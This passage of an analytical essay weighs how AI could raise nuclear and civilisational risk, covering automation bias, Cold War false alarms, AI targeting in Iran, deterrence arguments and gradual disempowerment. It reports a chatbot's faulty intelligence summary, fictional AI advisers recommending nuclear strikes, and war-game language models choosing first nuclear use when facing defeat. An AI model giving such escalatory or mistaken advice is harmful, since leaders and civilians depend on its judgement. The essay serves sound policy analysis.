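One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement. Boarding a ship falls far short of war between nuclear powers, and China might have limited itself to a protest. Still, the case closely resembles the faulty summary in the hypothetical crisis and shows that such a report can get as far as a military operation. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the mistake happened under direct human supervision. An analyst put the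 question to the chatbot and passed on the answer.

Automation bias tends to grow when people are busy, when the machine has usually been right, and when checking its output takes effort. A system that is right 99 times in 100 can cause more of it than one that often fails, because users lose the habit of checking. This danger would exist even if AI's advice were no more aggressive than people's, a question researchers have studied in war games with language models.

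AI could also prevent errors. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks by examining an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other software could spot unusual readings from a faulty sensor. Both would improve warning systems, which have a history of technical failures. They would help less with a real but unusual event, such as a rocket launch during a crisis, because the difficulty then is judging what the other government intends. Engineers also have no data from a real nuclear attack to test such software on.

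Even accurate information may not produce good decisions. Slovic and Lin describe a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults considered a ground war with Iran that the United States could win. Support for ending the war with a nuclear strike instead was 31.6 per cent among those told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 per cent among those told it would kill 2 million. The twentyfold increase in deaths made almost no difference to support, an effect known as psychic numbing.

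When the researchers later showed people both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but overall support for a nuclear strike rose to 40 per cent, mostly for the smaller one, which now looked moderate. An AI system that ranks options for a president would have to choose which ones to display together, and that choice could shift the decision even if the system made no factual error. However, the participants were members of the public answering a questionnaire, while presidents have advisers and must live with the results. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people react to the options they are shown than of how often a leader would choose a nuclear one.

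### Small conflicts under a nuclear stalemate

An ambiguous intrusion is most dangerous when two states are already fighting or close to it. The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in 1961 that a stable nuclear balance can make smaller conflicts more likely, because each side may feel freer to use force at lower levels if it is confident that the other will not start an all-out nuclear war. *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) applies this idea to AI.

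Johnson contrasts two interpretations of the paradox. In the "red-line model", fear of nuclear war limits the fighting, so a small conflict has a negligible chance of becoming a nuclear one. In the "brinkmanship model", which Johnson favours, every such conflict carries some risk of nuclear war that nobody can control, and states exploit that risk to win concessions. He borrows Robert Jervis's comparison of a crisis to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. Better brakes would not make the game safer, because the drivers would go faster to be equally frightening. If AI gave governments better warning, they might likewise take bolder steps until the danger returned to its old level.

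Johnson illustrates this with a fictional war over Taiwan in 2030. The United States and China have each rushed an AI advisory system into service before they finished testing it. At 06:30 a Taiwanese coastguard boat sinks a Chinese drone vessel. The American system detects Chinese mobile missile launchers moving and recommends a show of force, so at 07:25 the White House sends a bomber over the Taiwan Strait. The Chinese system interprets the activity as preparation for an attack and recommends striking first with conventional weapons, which Chinese leaders authorise at 07:50. Five minutes later the American system recommends a limited nuclear response. Millions die in the exchange that follows. Neither side uses fully autonomous weapons, and leaders approve the attacks.

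In another of Johnson's scenarios, an American bomber uses conventional weapons to attack a naval base on Hainan that houses China's nuclear-armed submarines. Beijing takes this as an attempt to destroy its deterrent and sets off a nuclear weapon high above the ocean near Hawaii.

Johnson offers the scenarios as illustrations, not predictions, and acknowledges that such fiction uses hypotheses nobody can falsify. The early steps of the 2030 war are plausible, since each government sees the other's precautions as threats. The last step is much less plausible, because a president would have to use nuclear weapons within minutes on a machine's recommendation while the United States could still respond with conventional forces. The scenario gives little reason to believe that any president would do so. Real conflicts between nuclear powers, such as those between India and Pakistan, have so far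 ended without nuclear use, which is the usual outcome under both models.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Cold War warning systems produced false reports of nuclear attack, which give some evidence of how people respond to them. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American warning centre in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a test scenario had got into the live computers. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and dismissed the alarm after about six minutes. By then, fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off, though the president was not on board.

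On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's bombers and land-based missiles, showed a changing number of incoming missiles. A faulty 46-cent computer chip was putting the digit 2 into messages that should have contained only zeros. Bomber crews started their engines. Within minutes officers concluded that the alarm was false, because the displays at different command posts disagreed and the sensors showed no attack. The fault caused another false alarm three days later.

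The Soviet alarm came on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner. A new satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more, because its sensors had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not begin a war with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radars had not confirmed the attack. By his own account, 23 minutes passed before he could be certain he was right.

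In each case people caught the error by comparing the warning with something that did not share its fault. In 1979 and 1980 they checked the sensor data, while Petrov relied largely on his idea of what a real attack would look like. An AI system that merges all the evidence into one assessment could make such comparisons harder, unless operators can still see each source separately.

We can infer little about the chance of failure from three successes. If each alarm had the same independent chance *f* of leading to a launch, the chance of no launch in all three would be (1 − *f*)³, which stays above 5 per cent until *f* reaches about 63 per cent. By the same standard, even 100 alarms without a launch would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 3 per cent. The true rate is probably far lower than these limits, since a launch would have required several more decisions. If Petrov had reported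 an attack, for example, his superiors could still have waited for the radars to confirm it. But none of the three alarms happened during a war, when leaders would already have expected an attack and found a false warning easier to believe.

### AI-supported targeting in Iran

The 2026 war with Iran gives more recent evidence of how people work with military AI under time pressure. Agahi notes that American forces used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets, which greatly shortened the process. They used it to pick thousands of targets, according to The Decoder.

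On 28 February, the first day of the war, an American missile strike hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. Agahi gives the death toll as more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The strike and the deaths are well established, but AI's role is not. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. According to The Decoder, the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. Agahi nevertheless treats the strike as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them.

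These accounts are partly compatible. If analysts overlooked the note, the mistake was human, but a faster process could still have left them less time to catch it. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics at a Washington hearing in September made a similar point about AI targeting in general. But Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who had led military AI projects, said there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence, and that the military had neglected targeting as a career for two decades.

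Minab is evidence about conventional targeting, where officers well below presidential level approve large numbers of strikes. A nuclear launch needs a presidential decision, and warning officers use two kinds of sensor to check for an attack. Minab does not show that those safeguards would fail, but it does show that human approval gives little protection when the approver never sees the crucial fact.

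### What human control can and cannot prevent

The usual answer to these dangers is to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them, as Britain, France and the United States had already done in 2022. An American defence law passed in December 2024 made it national policy to require human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, but neither the United States nor Russia supported it.

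A senior official said in a statement quoted by Futurism that the Trump administration also supports human control over nuclear weapons. But Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Hirsh in 2025 that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether and how to use AI in nuclear command.

These pledges address a serious danger. If a computer could have launched Soviet missiles automatically in 1983, Petrov's doubts would have made no difference. But the pledges mostly concern the final decision, and AI is already entering the work that comes before it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support among AI's uses. A president who receives the mistaken 21 per cent estimate from the hypothetical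 crisis can reject it but has no particular reason to, and the president's approval proves only that the order is genuine, not that the warning behind it was true.

People catch such errors when they have separate evidence and enough time to consult it. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship had both. A president facing a reported missile attack might have less than ten minutes and a single briefing in which every adviser relies on the same AI assessment. Adding more advisers would not help much, because they would all share any error in it.

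The Nuclear Threat Initiative therefore recommends fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent and comprehensive examinations of how a nuclear system could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Reviewers could trace a warning from the sensor to the president and check, for instance, whether software might count one report three times. Congress ordered such a review of American nuclear weapons in 2021. The organisation wants all nuclear-armed states to conduct reviews that cover AI, but it warns that older assumptions may no longer hold, including that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. If a developer updates an AI model every few months, the version under review could be out of date before the reviewers finish.

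Governments can also limit the harm from an undetected error by planning to launch only after enemy warheads land. To accept that delay, leaders must be confident that enough of their weapons would survive.

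## The case that nuclear deterrence will hold

James Fearon's work on the commitment problem underlies much of the fear of an AI breakthrough, but he does not expect AI to upset the nuclear balance. He explains why in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, an essay in the RAND Corporation collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment reached a similar conclusion in *Foreign Affairs* and explained their reasons at length in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours.

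Fearon notes that a nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before 1945, a country's ability to resist invasion depended on its forces, its economy and its allies. North Korea has less than half South Korea's population and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous. Fearon infers that even enormous economic growth from AGI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival, or coerce it over anything vital.

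He compares conventional war between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a nuclear confrontation to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. War therefore remains possible, especially over places such as Taiwan and Kashmir. A state could escape the auction only by destroying nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or stopping nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

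This view also bears on whether to race to build AGI. Goldstein and Salib, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, argue that the winner will not "rule the world" if AGI leaves deterrence intact, and that the danger is grave whoever wins if AGI undermines it.

### Defenders can adapt, often cheaply

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect states to answer each new way of finding nuclear weapons with a new way of hiding them. Many of these methods are simple, such as covering roads with netting, building dummy missile launchers or playing recordings of submarines under water, and they don't require AI as good as the attacker's. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, RAND researcher Edward Geist thinks AI could even help the side that is hiding, by improving military deception and acting as a "fog of war machine".

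A state could also change how it bases or delivers its weapons. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences could not stop. A colleague of Fearon's suggests that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States and Russia could move missile submarines into Lake Superior and Lake Baikal.

Fearon compares the reply that a superintelligence would see through all of this to Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which players invent the rules as they go. If AI can have any power that physics allows, he says, nobody can usefully discuss policy. One limit he suggests is that no AI could predict the result of a general's private coin toss, because it would lack the necessary information. He concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the world's five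 biggest problems.

States have sometimes been slow to adapt. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy cites research suggesting that the Soviet Union was slow to respond. The United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal, so deterrence survived, but the weakness lasted for years.

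Adaptation can also create new dangers. Mobile launchers that drive faster have more accidents. A government that fears losing contact with its forces may let lower-ranking officers order a launch. Winter-Levy says the result could be "a very destabilising, potentially scary world" even if every major power could still retaliate. Adaptation is therefore a good reason to expect second-strike capability to survive, but a weaker reason to expect fewer accidents or false alarms.

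### Ideas have to become forces

Even if an AI system could design a new weapon in an afternoon, people would still have to build factories, test the weapon, train crews and change military plans. Fearon expects conflicting interests within organisations to slow this work, however good the design. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American missile defence system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's. Rivals would have years to watch the construction and respond.

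The Pentagon has so far put little AI into nuclear operations. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) reported in June that this work was "clearly taking a back seat" to other uses. Some of it continued, including the use of AI in cybersecurity for nuclear command, control and communications, but the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work. This is some evidence that institutions move slowly in the nuclear field, although the pace may reflect priorities more than an inability to go faster. AI could also still influence a nuclear decision indirectly, through its use in intelligence analysis.

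Armed forces can adopt new software much faster than new missiles, as the AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war showed. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in that war, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Winter-Levy accepts that rapid progress in software could be a problem. Rivals would notice if the United States filled the ocean with sensors, but might not notice if it suddenly became much better at analysing data it already collects.

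Procurement delays affect both sides, so they protect a state only if the attacker's preparations are slow and visible. In a hypothetical case, an attacker needs two years to build new sensors, while its rival notices after six months and needs a year to build decoys. The decoys are ready six months before the sensors. If the attacker instead needs only a month to update its software, and the rival takes a year to find out and another year to build decoys, the rival is exposed for 23 months.

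Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that better software is only part of a disarming strike. Governments would also have to change their plans, test the whole system and rehearse thousands of steps without alarming the rival. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that a mobile launcher can move while the attacker is passing on the launcher's location and sending a missile. Errors that commanders can tolerate in a conventional bombing campaign would be disastrous in an attempt to disarm a nuclear power.

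### Leaders would need near certainty

An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and silos at almost the same moment, and small chances of failure add up over thousands of steps. Engineers can improve a complex system such as air traffic control by watching it work every day, but nobody can practise a real first strike. An attacker also cannot safely test malicious software on a rival's nuclear command network, because the rival might mistake the test for the start of an attack. The attacker could build a copy of the network, but the copy's accuracy would depend on how much the attacker knew about the real network, which is a closely guarded secret.

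Lalwani asks her listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to trust this claim enough to fire hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons. Destroying the enemy's command network might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has ceased to exist.

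Winter-Levy also points out that when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union. American leaders thought the public would not tolerate such an attack, and they did not want another war. The precedent is reassuring but limited, since the early American arsenal was small and few people then expected a rival to gain overwhelming power within months.

Experts disagree about how certain of success leaders would need to be before attacking. Many academic theorists think that even a few surviving enemy weapons would make victory meaningless, but American policy has long followed "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. A government that follows this approach might attack without expecting to destroy every enemy weapon if it believed that nuclear war was coming anyway. Pimpale (2026) likewise argues in *An AI Capabilities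 Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large enough lead in AI could make deterrence fail, and notes that military planners have long considered crippling an enemy's nuclear forces.

Fearon thinks a planned attack is unlikely even if AI improves the odds of a first strike, because few leaders would see enough advantage in it to justify the risk. He is more worried about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. The need for near certainty that a first strike would succeed is therefore a strong restraint in general, but a much weaker one for a leader who no longer believes peace is possible.

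### Wars usually start from politics

In *Emerging Technology and Intra-War Escalation Risks* (2019), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge used three Cold War cases to examine whether new technology makes wars escalate. She concluded that technology is "a sometimes necessary, but rarely sufficient, condition for escalation". When leaders escalate, they usually have political or strategic reasons first and then look for the means.

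One of her cases is MC 48, the strategy NATO adopted in 1954, which relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation. According to South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns*, a review of her article, NATO made the threat when the technology to carry it out was still rudimentary, and policymakers became more cautious as the technology improved. If new weapons had been driving escalation, one would expect policymakers to have become less cautious.

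The review finds a similar pattern in South Asia. Pakistan's 1999 operation in the Kargil sector of Kashmir followed an old plan and served aims that predated its nuclear weapons. In 2019 India bombed targets inside Pakistan without advanced Rafale fighters, and its prime minister later regretted not having them.

These cases count against the idea that a new technology would push contented governments into war. They are less reassuring where a serious dispute already exists, as it does over Taiwan. Also, if several leaders would like to disarm a rival but none can, a technology that makes it possible could cause a war even though their motives are entirely political.

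Talmadge looks closely at technologies that make leaders think they would gain by striking first, which is what many people fear from AI. She still sees leaders' willingness to manipulate risk as the main cause. But South Asian Voices suggests that technology may play a more independent role between India and Pakistan, neighbours of unequal strength whose forces often clash at the border.

### How AI could make crises safer

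Some defenders of deterrence think AI could reduce the danger. Horowitz and the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* both point out that if AI recognised a missile launch sooner, leaders would have more time to consider their response. The benefit depends on whether officers trust the system to the right degree. Horowitz expects people to trust many technologies too much at first, then too little, before expectations match performance. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better weapons that were already available. Officers who similarly distrusted a good AI system might ignore its correct finding that an alarm was false.

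Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, goes further in her essay in the RAND collection. She argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. Fast progress that rivals can observe might therefore be safer than slow progress in secret. Once AGI exists, governments could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a military move, or how a blockade would affect politics at home. Kreps does not expect them to share one system, but they could each build their own and agree on common assumptions and tests, so that diplomats could work from similar estimates.

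She also suggests that governments could check a rival's progress by tracking computing power, auditing hardware and looking at energy use, none of which would require them to publish a model's code. These checks, like a treaty limit on chips, would miss improvements in algorithms.

Kreps assumes that the leading governments and companies will accept a moderate level of openness. She acknowledges that a country could lose out by revealing its progress while its rival hides its own, and that China might prefer secrecy. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that rapid competition leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's case for racing therefore depends on how likely openness is, because speed without openness would bring the large, hard-to-measure shift in power that Rendall and colleagues fear.

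Leo Keay argues more modestly in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* that AI can aid understanding. He ran language models hundreds of times through scenarios that included a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a war between the United States, China and Russia in 2035. The models tended to use nuclear weapons first when they faced defeat in a regional war, well before the state itself was in danger. Nuclear use was usually limited, and it more often led to stalemate or bargaining than to victory.

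These results only partly support the view that deterrence will hold. They suggest that a nuclear war might stay limited, but also that leaders might start one without facing national collapse. Keay reached similar conclusions in exercises with human players. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he had given the models material from war games, along with military doctrine and historical cases. He values the simulations for revealing possible paths to escalation, not as predictions. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, also recommends using language models to study escalation, but opposes reducing human involvement in launch decisions.

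### When a safe arsenal looks unsafe

Like Rendall and colleagues, Karl Mueller warns in the RAND collection that mistaken beliefs about AI could be as dangerous as real capabilities.

Fearon proposes making retaliatory forces so robust that their owners have less to fear. He also thinks exaggerated claims about AI add to the problem by encouraging panic and expensive arms races. Winter-Levy and Lalwani want governments to check nuclear systems for weaknesses that AI could exploit, bring AI and nuclear experts together, and avoid describing AI as a wonder weapon that one country must get first. These measures could reduce false fears, but only if rivals can see enough of the improvements to believe in them.

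Uncertainty can encourage caution. A government that suspects an enemy has penetrated its military networks cannot be sure that its own attack would work. Fearon thinks this uncertainty could be "a mild force for peace" if both sides share it. But a government that doubted only its ability to retaliate might reach a more dangerous conclusion.

The case for stable deterrence is also stronger for countries with large arsenals than for those with small ones. Horowitz argues that states confident in their second-strike capability have less reason to take risks with AI. The United States can move slowly, while North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted to automate warning or launch decisions because they feel vulnerable.

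Fearon expects AI's most worrying effects on security to come from outside the nuclear balance. He fears it will help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons, and spread propaganda that destroys the trust governments need to act. He thinks the loss of trust has already begun and "does not even need that much help from AI".

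## The case that slow erosion matters more than any single invention

Fearon's worry about trust suggests another way civilisation could break down. Societies might weaken over decades as inequality grows, citizens stop believing their governments, and nobody maintains the systems everyone depends on. A war, a cyber attack or a new technology could then start the collapse, but a healthier society would have survived the same event.

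The Global Scenario Group, an international team that the Stockholm Environment Institute convened in 1995 to study sustainable development, developed a version of this idea. In its scenarios, new inventions play only a small part in what goes wrong.

### How a conventional world breaks down

*Branch Points* (Gallopin, Hammond and colleagues, 1997) sorted possible futures for the twenty-first century into three classes with two variants each. *Great Transition* (Raskin, Banuri and colleagues, 2002) kept the scheme and renamed one variant.

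| Class | Variant | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional Worlds | Market Forces ("Reference" in 1997) | Global markets drive development, and social and environmental problems come second |
| Conventional Worlds | Policy Reform | Governments act together to reduce poverty and protect the environment |
| Barbarization | Breakdown | Conflict spreads, institutions disintegrate and economies collapse |
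| Barbarization | Fortress World | Elites prevent collapse by force and rule an impoverished majority from protected enclaves |
| Great Transitions | Eco-communalism | People live in largely self-reliant local communities |
| Great Transitions | New Sustainability Paradigm | New values reshape global industrial society without dismantling it |

Breakdown starts from a conventional world that looks successful by many measures. In the 2002 projections for Market Forces, world economic output more than quadruples between 1995 and 2050. But nearly a billion people remain hungry, and the gap in average income between industrialised and other countries grows from about $20,000 to $55,000.

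Gallopin and colleagues describe how such a world could break down. Rich countries cut development aid. People in poor countries see on their screens a way of life they cannot have, and many migrate. Fisheries collapse, which deprives a billion people of their main source of protein, and small armed conflicts multiply. Governments move money from maintenance to security, so infrastructure decays and they have less to spend on the next crisis. Eventually markets and governments can no longer cope with the problems.

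The outcome then depends on the institutions that still hold power, such as armed forces, large corporations and alliances of countries. If they compete, nobody restores order and Breakdown follows. Refugees destabilise neighbouring regions, global finance and trade fail, and industry shrinks. Technical ability declines and the population eventually falls. These conditions could last for many decades, so the scenario is a civilisational breakdown in the sense used here. If the institutions instead unite to protect themselves, they create a Fortress World, which keeps its technology and a brutal order. It could still slide into Breakdown later if the majority revolts while the elites quarrel.

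Gallopin and colleagues did consider sudden shocks, which they call "sideswipes", such as a world war, a pandemic or "miracle" technologies. A sideswipe could redirect any of the six scenarios, but none depends on one. They expected many small conflicts "rather than big wars" in the Barbarization scenarios, and thought the end of the Cold War had reduced the military threat for the time being. Terrorists do use nuclear weapons in the Fortress World story of 2002, but after years of growing poverty and resentment.

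The scenarios exclude a nuclear war between great powers from the start, so they do not compare it with slow decay. The darker ones were also written partly as warnings. Breakdown explains coherently how erosion could end in collapse, but it provides no evidence that erosion is the most likely cause.

### Which future arrived

In 2022 the Great Transition Initiative, a network that grew out of the 2002 essay, asked contributors which scenario the world was living in. Raskin (2022), in *Which Future Are We Living In?*, answered that it was a mixture of all six. Market Forces was still dominant but weaker than in 2002. Policy Reform had gained ground through UN development goals and climate agreements, although he considered much of this progress rhetorical. Authoritarian leaders were exploiting fear and anger. He thought that if they prevailed but could not build a worldwide police state,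 Breakdown would become ever more plausible.

Al Hammond, who had helped to write both earlier works, thought the world was still largely stuck in Conventional Worlds, with growing signs of Fortress World and Breakdown. In *High-Tech and High-Risk*, Hammond (2022) said that tension between the United States and China was splitting global markets, and that the threat of a major nuclear disaster in Ukraine had brought Breakdown closer. He also listed new military technologies, including drones, hypersonic missiles, AI-guided fighter jets and battle-management software. He concluded that they would make a global war much more destructive, but did not argue that they would cause one. The dangers he named were political, such as the dispute over Taiwan and the behaviour of North Korea and Russia.

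This is weak evidence for the slow view. Raskin and Hammond were assessing scenarios they had helped to create, and a mixture of all six would describe almost any year. Raskin also noted that the scenarios had imagined a worse crisis for this period than the one that happened. Between 2002 and 2022 the world went through a financial crash, a pandemic and several wars without a general collapse. This could mean that global society is resilient or that it has been using up its reserves, and the retrospective does not show which.

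### AI as a source of slow damage

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies similar reasoning to AI. It contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. A "decisive" risk is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence taking over. An "accumulative" risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

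Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, and criminals routinely break into household devices. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs. Then an AI-driven cyber attack hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer trust any source of information resist efforts to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

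In this scenario war follows the breakdown and makes it worse, whereas the usual argument about AI and nuclear weapons puts war first. But the trigger, simultaneous blackouts on three continents, would be a grave emergency even in a healthy world, so the scenario does not show how much of the damage comes from the earlier decay.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of human influence that needs no trigger. It argues that economies and states serve people fairly well because both depend on people. About 60 per cent of American national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and governments need citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials. If AI does this work better, companies and governments that keep relying on humans will lose out to those that do not, and people will lose the influence they had because they were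 needed.

Attempts to protect people in one area can weaken them in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens can still buy what they need, but they depend on the state for money and the state no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose rulers can be less attentive to their citizens.

This process could end without a civilisational breakdown. In the milder version, the economy grows and public services work well, but humans no longer direct them. People struggle to obtain food, land and energy only in the extreme version, because AI systems outbid them. The argument still applies to war, since Kulveit and colleagues consider the ability of security forces' staff to question or refuse orders a safeguard. Stanislav Petrov used similar discretion in 1983, and a state that replaced such officers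 with software would lose that safeguard without any single decision seeming important.

### How small harms make an ordinary shock dangerous

Gallopin and colleagues give a general reason why gradual damage can lead to sudden change. Systems of government, economies and cultures change slowly, and they normally limit the effects of fast events such as a jump in prices. As a society becomes more complex, it can become brittle, and a minor event may then push it into a very different state. In Kasirzadeh's account, a disturbance begins in one place, spreads through the links between systems, grows as failures overload other parts, and crosses a threshold beyond which the whole system changes. For instance, a trading error can set off a chain of automated sales.

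A simple calculation shows how much gradual damage could matter. Suppose the chance of a shock in any year is 1 in 10 for severity 1 or more, 1 in 100 for severity 2 or more, and 1 in 1,000 for severity 3 or more, with the same pattern in between. A society that can absorb everything below severity 3 then has about a 4 per cent chance of collapsing within 40 years.

Now suppose that small harms steadily lower this limit from 3 to 1 over the same period. After *t* years the limit is 3 − *t*/20, and the annual chance of collapse is 10 to the power of minus that number. The chance of collapse within 40 years rises to about 56 per cent, even though shocks have not become more common or more severe. It is only about 7 per cent in the first 20 years, so people could live through half the decline and see little sign of danger. By the end, a shock of a size that occurs about once a decade is enough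 to cause collapse.

The numbers are invented, and real harms would not simply add together. Kasirzadeh expects them to reinforce each other, as when surveillance provokes resistance and governments respond with more surveillance. That would speed up the decline, though repairs would slow it.

### One cyber attack on two power grids

Two hypothetical states each need 100 units of electricity at peak times. The first can produce 125 units, and the second only 102 because its government has put off investment for years. The same cyber attack removes 20 units of capacity from each. The first state can still produce 105 units, enough to meet peak demand, but the second can produce only 82 and falls short by almost a fifth.

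The difference then grows. The first state has enough spare equipment and engineers to repair the damage within days. The second needs weeks, during which water pumps and payment systems fail. Its government announces that each district will lose power in turn, but few people believe it. A forged video spreads the rumour that some districts will never be reconnected. Crowds storm fuel depots, and repair crews refuse to work without protection.

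The two states may also respond differently abroad. Leaders of the first can take a month to find out who attacked them, while leaders of the second face riots and have a strong motive to blame an enemy at once. If both countries in the dispute have nuclear weapons, a hasty accusation could start a dangerous crisis.

The same attack triggered the emergency in both states, so only their different vulnerability can explain why one had a week of disruption and the other fell into disorder. An investigator who looked only at the malicious software would miss most of what went wrong in the second state.

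Vulnerability matters most for medium-sized shocks. Neither state would run short of power if the attack removed one unit, and both would if it removed 40. The difference in their spare capacity affects the outcome only when the loss is more than 2 units and no more than 25. If an AI breakthrough allowed attacks far above that range, they would overwhelm well-run states too, and slow erosion would explain much less of the outcome.

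### Would people let the decline continue?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. He criticises both Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that technology drives society in one direction and for including only feedback that increases the danger. He expects people to organise against AI if it takes their jobs or freedom, as English textile workers did when they smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. People whose income depends on AI would organise to defend it. He also expects the results to differ between countries, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions.

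Both papers discuss opposing forces, so the charge that they ignore them is too strong. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk includes temporary recoveries, and she says researchers still need to learn how to recognise when stabilising feedback can no longer contain a crisis. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and stop their own loss of influence. They answer that companies could use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, and that governments could use AI to predict and shut down protests.

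But this answer shows only that resistance could fail. Jedlička's point about differences between countries is his best, because a permanent, worldwide loss of human influence would require resistance to fail almost everywhere. His historical examples help him less, because he concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. They are evidence that people resist new technology, but much weaker evidence that people can change its course.

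In the earlier calculation, if repairs and reforms only halved the rate of decline, so that the limit fell from 3 to 2 instead of to 1, the chance of collapse within 40 years would be about 14 per cent instead of 56.

Jedlička proposes a sudden event of his own, the "social singularity", a sharp break in society that people cause because they expect AI to reach a decisive threshold, whether or not it ever does. He compares such expectations to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Such unrest might stop AI development or provoke a crackdown that protects it. The idea resembles the argument about preventive war, except that the conflict may begin inside a country.

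He also accepts that a gradual decline could continue for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts it, which is close to Kasirzadeh's sequence of slow build-up and trigger. Their remaining disagreement is about the sudden event, which she expects to complete the collapse and he thinks might prevent one.

### A nuclear war that needs no decay

A large nuclear war could ruin even a society in excellent condition. If the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had ended in such a war, trusted institutions and spare generators would not have saved the cities that the missiles hit. In the calculation above, the war would be a shock far above severity 3, which no society could absorb, declining or not. This objection is serious because the slow view is best at explaining why moderate shocks sometimes do disproportionate damage.

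Erosion can still make nuclear war more likely, as in the earlier example of decaying treaties and hotlines. Leaders who are losing control at home may also take more risks abroad. But decline does not always lead to war. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 with thousands of nuclear weapons on its territory, and no nuclear war followed.

Erosion also affects recovery after a war. Countries outside the war zone would have to restart trade, replace lost suppliers and share food. This would be easier if they had reserves and governments that people believed, for the same reasons that the first state coped better with the attack on its grid.

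Suppose a large nuclear war has a 10 per cent chance of happening over some period, and a 30 per cent chance of causing a lasting breakdown if it does, for a combined risk of 3 per cent. If erosion doubles both probabilities, the combined risk rises to 12 per cent. Erosion then accounts for three-quarters of the risk, but the original 3 per cent would remain without any erosion. Whether erosion matters more than any single invention depends on the real values, which neither the Global Scenario Group nor Kasirzadeh estimates.

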